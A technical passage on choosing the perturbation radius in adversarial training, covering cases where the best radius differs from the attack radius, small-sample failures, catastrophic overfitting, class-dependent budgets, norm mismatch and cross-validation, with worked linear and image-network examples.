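With unlimited data, the training radius δ should equal the attack radius r, because adversarial training at δ = r then minimises R(β; r), the adversarial risk under attacks of that radius. In the regression of Y on X, the slope fitted at δ = 0.5 has an expected squared error of 1.758 under an attack with r = 0.5. Training at δ = 0.1 raises this to 1.951, and training at δ = 0.886 raises it to 2.

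The argument relies on the assumption that attackers perturb every input. If they perturb only half, the slope with the lowest average error is about 0.74, which the analyst gets by training at δ = 0.29 instead of 0.5. The argument also relies on the sample representing the population well. When data are limited, the best training radius can be larger or smaller than r.

### When the best radius is larger

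Even without an attack (r = 0), a positive δ can improve predictions by reducing sampling noise. With ten independent standard normal inputs, 100 observations, noise variance 1 and a true coefficient vector of length 1, the earlier formula for ℓ2 perturbations gives a best δ of about 0.11. A very weak attack barely changes this value, so the best δ is still well above r.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured error under attack for models trained at many radii in four linear settings, from simulated Gaussian inputs to wheat genetics. The best training radius was not always the attack radius. They don't explain the difference, but the interpolation threshold δ̄ may be one reason. Training removes some of the fitted noise only when its radius is above δ̄, so a radius above δ̄ may work best even when the attack radius is below it.

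### Small samples in which adversarial training backfires

In other small samples, adversarial training makes a model more vulnerable to the attack it trained on. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for a linear classifier with labels y of −1 or +1. The first input equals m·y, so it always reveals the label. The other d − 1 inputs are independent standard normal noise. The attacker can shift only the first input, by up to r < m, so a classifier that uses only that input never makes a mistake.

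With fewer examples than noise inputs, some combination of the noise inputs also separates the training classes perfectly. Let γ be the largest margin that such a combination, with weights of length 1, can achieve. Training to convergence gives the classifier with the largest smallest margin. It weights the first input and the noise combination in the ratio m − δ to γ, so its error under attack is

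Φ(−(m − δ)(m − r)/γ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Raising δ makes the one genuine input look weaker during training and leaves the noise inputs untouched, so the classifier relies more on noise.

One of their simulations has 50 examples, 1,000 inputs, m = 6 and r = 4. With γ at about 4.4, the formula gives the following errors.

| Training radius δ | Error without attack | Error under attack at r = 4 |
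|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 0 | 0.3% |
| 2 | Near 0 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 32% |

With 200 examples, γ falls to about 2, and the error at δ = r = 4 falls to about 2%. The result depends on the attack concentrating on the genuine input. It also holds for small ℓ1 attacks, because an ℓ1 attacker puts the whole perturbation on the input with the largest coefficient. Training against an ℓ2 attack of the same size would leave the classifier unchanged, as it does on all robustly separable data.

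The image experiments use attacks that hide part of the object. In one, the attacker brightens or darkens a bird by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves the background alone. A network already trained on ImageNet learns to tell water birds from land birds. With 20 training images and early stopping, its average error under attack was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. Adversarial training made predictions slightly less likely to change under attack, but it increased the error on unattacked images by more. With more than about 200 training images, adversarial training led to a lower error under attack than ordinary training.

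A more thorough search for perturbations can also do harm in small samples. Clarysse and colleagues trained models on small subsets of CIFAR-10 to resist an attacker who could black out any 2-by-2 square of an image. During training, they searched only a shortlist of promising positions for the square, and they found that a longer shortlist increased the error under attack. These results concern visible, targeted attacks and very small samples, so they don't justify reducing the usual radius on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

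### Radii at which more data hurt

More data usually fixes small-sample problems, but it can also make a model with a large δ less accurate on clean inputs. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) describe a case where every training example reduces clean accuracy. Points lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height h and a negative point at height −h. The classifier's boundary can have a different height in each column, and its height is 0 in columns with no training data.

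To protect a positive training point against perturbations of size δ, the boundary in its column has to drop to h − δ. If δ exceeds 2h, this is below −h, so the classifier now gets the negative point in that column wrong. A column with no training data has no errors, and a column with data has one error in two. The expected clean error after n examples is therefore

½(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

With 100 columns, the error rises from about 5% after ten examples to 32% after 100, and approaches 50% as n grows. When δ is below 2h, the error is zero for every n, because the radius is too small to turn one class's points into the other's.

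They also study two Gaussian classes with means ±μ, bounded coefficients and the linear loss −y·xᵀβ. They prove that the effect of more data on the clean loss depends on the radius. At small radii, more data always lower the loss. At radii somewhat below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data accumulate. At radii of μ or more, it eventually keeps rising.

The middle regime comes from an error in the formula for the trained coefficient. Let u be the average of y·x for one input. When |u| is below δ, the formula gives the coefficient the opposite sign to u, but a coefficient of zero has a lower worst-case loss. With that correction, the clean loss falls steadily with more data for every δ below μ, so the middle regime disappears from this model. When δ is above μ, more data still eventually raises the clean loss. In a small sample, u sometimes exceeds δ by chance and the input stays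 in the model, but in a large sample, u approaches μ, which is below δ, and the coefficient becomes zero.

More data can also hurt in the regression of Y on X. At δ = 0.886, the slope estimated from a single observation has an expected squared distance of 0.857 from the true slope of 1. With unlimited data, the estimated slope is exactly zero, so the squared distance is 1. In regression simulations by Min and colleagues, more data began to hurt at a radius between 0.6 and 0.8 for standard normal inputs, and between 4 and 7 for inputs generated by adding 1 to a Poisson variable with mean 5. They suggest that gaps between the Poisson values make those data more robust. The scale of the inputs is a simpler explanation, since the Poisson inputs average 6 and the normal ones average 0.8 in absolute value.

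They also simulated a classifier that minimises the number of errors, with μ and the standard deviation both equal to 1. Its clean error rose and then fell at radii between 0.7 and 1, so a middle regime may exist for other losses.

These results all measure error on clean inputs, so they are not evidence against training at the attack radius when attacks are certain. In the regression example, a slope of zero has the lowest possible error under an attack with r = 0.886. The results do mean that more data may not restore the clean accuracy lost to a large δ.

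### Training and evaluation radii in neural networks

For image networks with plenty of data, training well below the attack radius is usually a mistake. According to Clarysse and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues found that error under attack rises sharply once the training radius δ falls below the attack radius r. Training above the attack radius instead lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Huang and colleagues' 2026 network, trained at 8/255, did much better under attack at 2/255 than at 8/255, but finding out whether the larger training radius helps against the smaller attack would require a comparison with a network trained at 2/255.

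The radius an analyst sets may also differ from the radius that training actually covers. Single-step training perturbs each pixel by the full δ in the direction that first increases the loss. Suppose the loss at t grey levels along that direction exceeds the original loss by t(12 − t)/36. At δ = 4, the step raises the loss by 0.89, the largest increase possible within that radius along that direction. At δ = 12, the step leaves the loss unchanged, although a step of 6 grey levels would raise it by 1. A network can therefore reduce its training loss by curving the loss surface in this way, without becoming robust.

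This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and it explains the collapse of one-step training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 described earlier. It differs from robust overfitting, in which the network resists strong attacks on its training images. An analyst can detect catastrophic overfitting by attacking held-out images with a multi-step search during training. A sudden fall in accuracy on these images means the one-step search has stopped finding the harmful perturbations.

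Some methods raise the radius gradually. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, increase it linearly from zero over a fraction ρ of training and then hold it constant. With ρ = 0.8, 100 passes through the data and a final radius of 8/255, the radius reaches 4/255 after 40 passes. They reason that a network changes quickly early in training, so the perturbations that harm it most also change quickly. They prove an upper bound on the final adversarial risk. This bound grows with the changes in the perturbations, which are limited by keeping early perturbations small.

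In tests on CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, accuracy under attack improved as ρ rose to 0.8. Raising ρ too far increased clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack, because the network then trained too briefly at the full radius.

### Budgets that vary by example or class

A single δ can be too large for some examples and needlessly small for others. If two training inputs with different labels are 0.6 apart, their perturbation balls overlap at δ = 0.5. A radius of 0.3 for these two avoids the overlap, while an example far from the other class can keep 0.5. Several methods set the radius separately for each input to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy.

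Varying the radius by class addresses class imbalance. When classes differ in size, training favours the larger one, and in the earlier Gaussian example a larger common δ made this worse. A larger radius for the smaller class moves the boundary back toward the larger class.

Suppose a single input has variance 1 in both classes, with mean +2 in the smaller class, which has 20% of the examples, and mean −2 in the larger. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.35 and correctly classifies 95.1% of the smaller class and 99.1% of the larger. With a training radius of δ = 0.5 for both classes, the threshold rises to 0.46 and accuracy on the smaller class falls to 93.8%. With δ = 1.085 for the smaller class and 0.1 for the larger, the threshold falls to 0 and accuracy is 97.7% in both.

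Equalising the two classes' error rates raises the total clean error from 1.7% under ordinary training to 2.3%. In this example, counting each example of the smaller class four times in ordinary training would also move the threshold to 0. The unequal radii act as class weights and don't describe what an attacker can do. If the classes overlap too much or differ too much in size, no pair of radii makes their error rates equal.

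Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for Gaussian classes with many inputs and turn it into an algorithm for networks:

1. For each class y, divide the size of the largest class by the size of class y. Call the result K_y.
2. Compute √(log K_y), which is zero for the largest class, and its average M over all training examples.
3. Set the class radius to δ_y = (1 − α)δ + αδ·√(log K_y)/M, where α between 0 and 1 controls how much the radii differ.
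4. At each training step, multiply δ_y by the current value of the gradual schedule.
5. Search for the worst perturbation of each image within its class's radius, and update the network on the perturbed images.

The average radius over the training set is δ. Suppose there are ten classes whose sizes fall by a constant factor from each class to the next, and the largest is 50 times the size of the smallest. With δ = 8/255 and α = 0.5, the network trains at radius 4/255 on the largest class and about 16/255 on the smallest. If the attacker uses r = 8/255, the training radius is below the attack radius for some classes and above it for others.

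They justify fixing the average movement by saying that it keeps the perturbed data within order-∞ Wasserstein distance δ of the original data. But the average bounds only the order-1 distance, and some images move by twice δ.

The experiments used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest. The following figures are accuracies on the smallest 80% of classes under a 20-step attack with radius 8/255. The second method already corrects for class sizes in its loss.

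| Base method | Without class budgets | Best competing add-on | With class budgets and schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 13.28% | 15.41% | 16.32% |
| Adversarial training with a balanced loss | 18.79% | 22.46% | 23.34% |

The advantage over the best competitor is about one percentage point in both rows. For plain adversarial training on a subset of small ImageNet pictures, the full method raised the corresponding accuracy only from 14.04% to 14.71%. Setting α too high also lowered accuracy under attack.

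### Matching the norm

Training with a radius of the right size gives little protection if the norm is wrong. In the earlier Gaussian problem with one strong input and 25 weak ones, ℓ∞ training reduces the error under an ℓ∞ attack of r = 0.3 from 34.9% to 24.2%. ℓ2 training leaves the error at 34.9% because it does not change the direction of the weights. Raising the ℓ2 radius to 1.53, so that the ball contains every permitted ℓ∞ perturbation, still gives the same classifier.

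The reverse mismatch is also harmful. The ℓ∞-trained classifier relies on the strong input alone, so its error under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5 is 30.9%. The ordinary classifier spreads its weight over all 26 inputs and has an error of 9.6% under the same attack.

When a regression model fits its training data exactly, this kind of mismatch multiplies the earlier bound on the rise in error by the square root of the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100.

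Analysts often add a separate penalty on the weights to adversarial training, and this penalty has a norm too. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, ask which norm works best. They study linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, and add λΣ|βⱼ|^q to the adversarial loss. At q = 2 this is a ridge penalty, and at q = 1 it is a Lasso penalty. They let the numbers of examples and inputs grow in proportion, which reduces the error to a function of three quantities that they can compute:

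- how well the weights align with the true ones;
- the length of the weights;
- the dual norm of the weights, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks.

With as many examples as inputs and the best λ for each q, the best q moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the ℓ∞ attack grew stronger. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed with the calculations.

The choice of penalty matters most when data are scarce and attacks are strong. Vilucchio and colleagues split the error under attack into ordinary errors and correct predictions that the attacker can overturn. As the number of examples per input approached zero, the error from overturned predictions vanished only with the ℓ1 penalty. With few examples, a separate ℓ1 penalty helps even though the adversarial loss already contains the ℓ1 norm.

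They find the same pattern when the attacker can move inputs further in some directions than in others. The best penalty then restricts the weights most in the directions where the attacker can move inputs furthest. An analyst can therefore keep δ at the attack radius and use a separate penalty to control sampling noise. This does not always work: in the experiments of Clarysse and colleagues, adversarial training still did worse with 20 images after they had tuned a ridge-type penalty on the weights.

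### Three ways to choose δ on one dataset

An analyst who does not simply set δ = r can choose it in three main ways:

- **Cross-validation on clean loss** looks for the lowest standard risk. It needs no information about the attacker or the noise level.
- **Cross-validation on attacked loss** looks for the lowest adversarial risk. It requires the attack radius, the norm and a way to find strong perturbations of held-out examples. For a linear model, the closed form gives the worst case exactly.
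- **The noise-free rule** sets δ to a multiple of ‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁, where ξ is simulated standard normal noise. It aims for accurate clean predictions and requires only the inputs and a multiple. The analyst fits the model once, whereas five-fold cross-validation over 20 radii requires 100 fits.

A hypothetical regression has 2,500 observations and 50 standardised, uncorrelated inputs. Five inputs have a coefficient of 0.4, the other 45 are irrelevant, and the noise has variance 1. The attacker knows the response and can shift every input by r = 0.1. In this case, ℓ∞ adversarial training moves all the least squares coefficients towards zero by about the same amount, and sets to zero those that are too small. The expected results are approximately as follows.

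| Procedure | δ | Squared error, no attack | Squared error, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 1.020 | 1.532 |
| Cross-validation on clean loss | 0.028 | 1.007 | 1.367 |
| Noise-free rule with a multiple of 0.5 | 0.031 | 1.007 | 1.359 |
| Cross-validation on attacked loss | 0.10 | 1.039 | 1.319 |

The two procedures that do not account for the attacker give similar radii. Both remove most of the irrelevant coefficients, which improves clean accuracy and provides most of the available protection. Cross-validation on attacked loss selects a radius equal to the attack radius, because 2,500 observations are plenty for this problem. Against a weaker attacker with r = 0.01, it would select about 0.036, more than three times the attack radius, because sampling noise then matters more than the attack.

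The noise-free rule depends heavily on the multiple chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.5 on the wheat data because they found the value of 3 in their theorem too conservative. In the hypothetical dataset, a multiple of 3 gives a δ of about 0.19 and a clean error of about 1.15, which is worse than least squares. A multiple of 0.5 worked well on one dataset, but checking it on another still requires held-out data.

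The right loss for cross-validation depends on how often attacks occur. Moving from δ = 0.028 to δ = 0.10 raises the error on clean inputs by 0.033 and lowers the error on attacked inputs by 0.048, so it reduces the average error only if attackers reach more than about 40% of inputs. An analyst who can estimate the share of inputs that attackers reach can cross-validate on a mixture of clean and attacked loss weighted to match.

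The candidate radii should include δ = 0, since ordinary training can be more robust in small samples. But in very small samples, cross-validation may be too noisy to detect this. With 20 held-out images, a single error changes the measured error rate by 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4.4-point difference between the two methods in the bird experiment.
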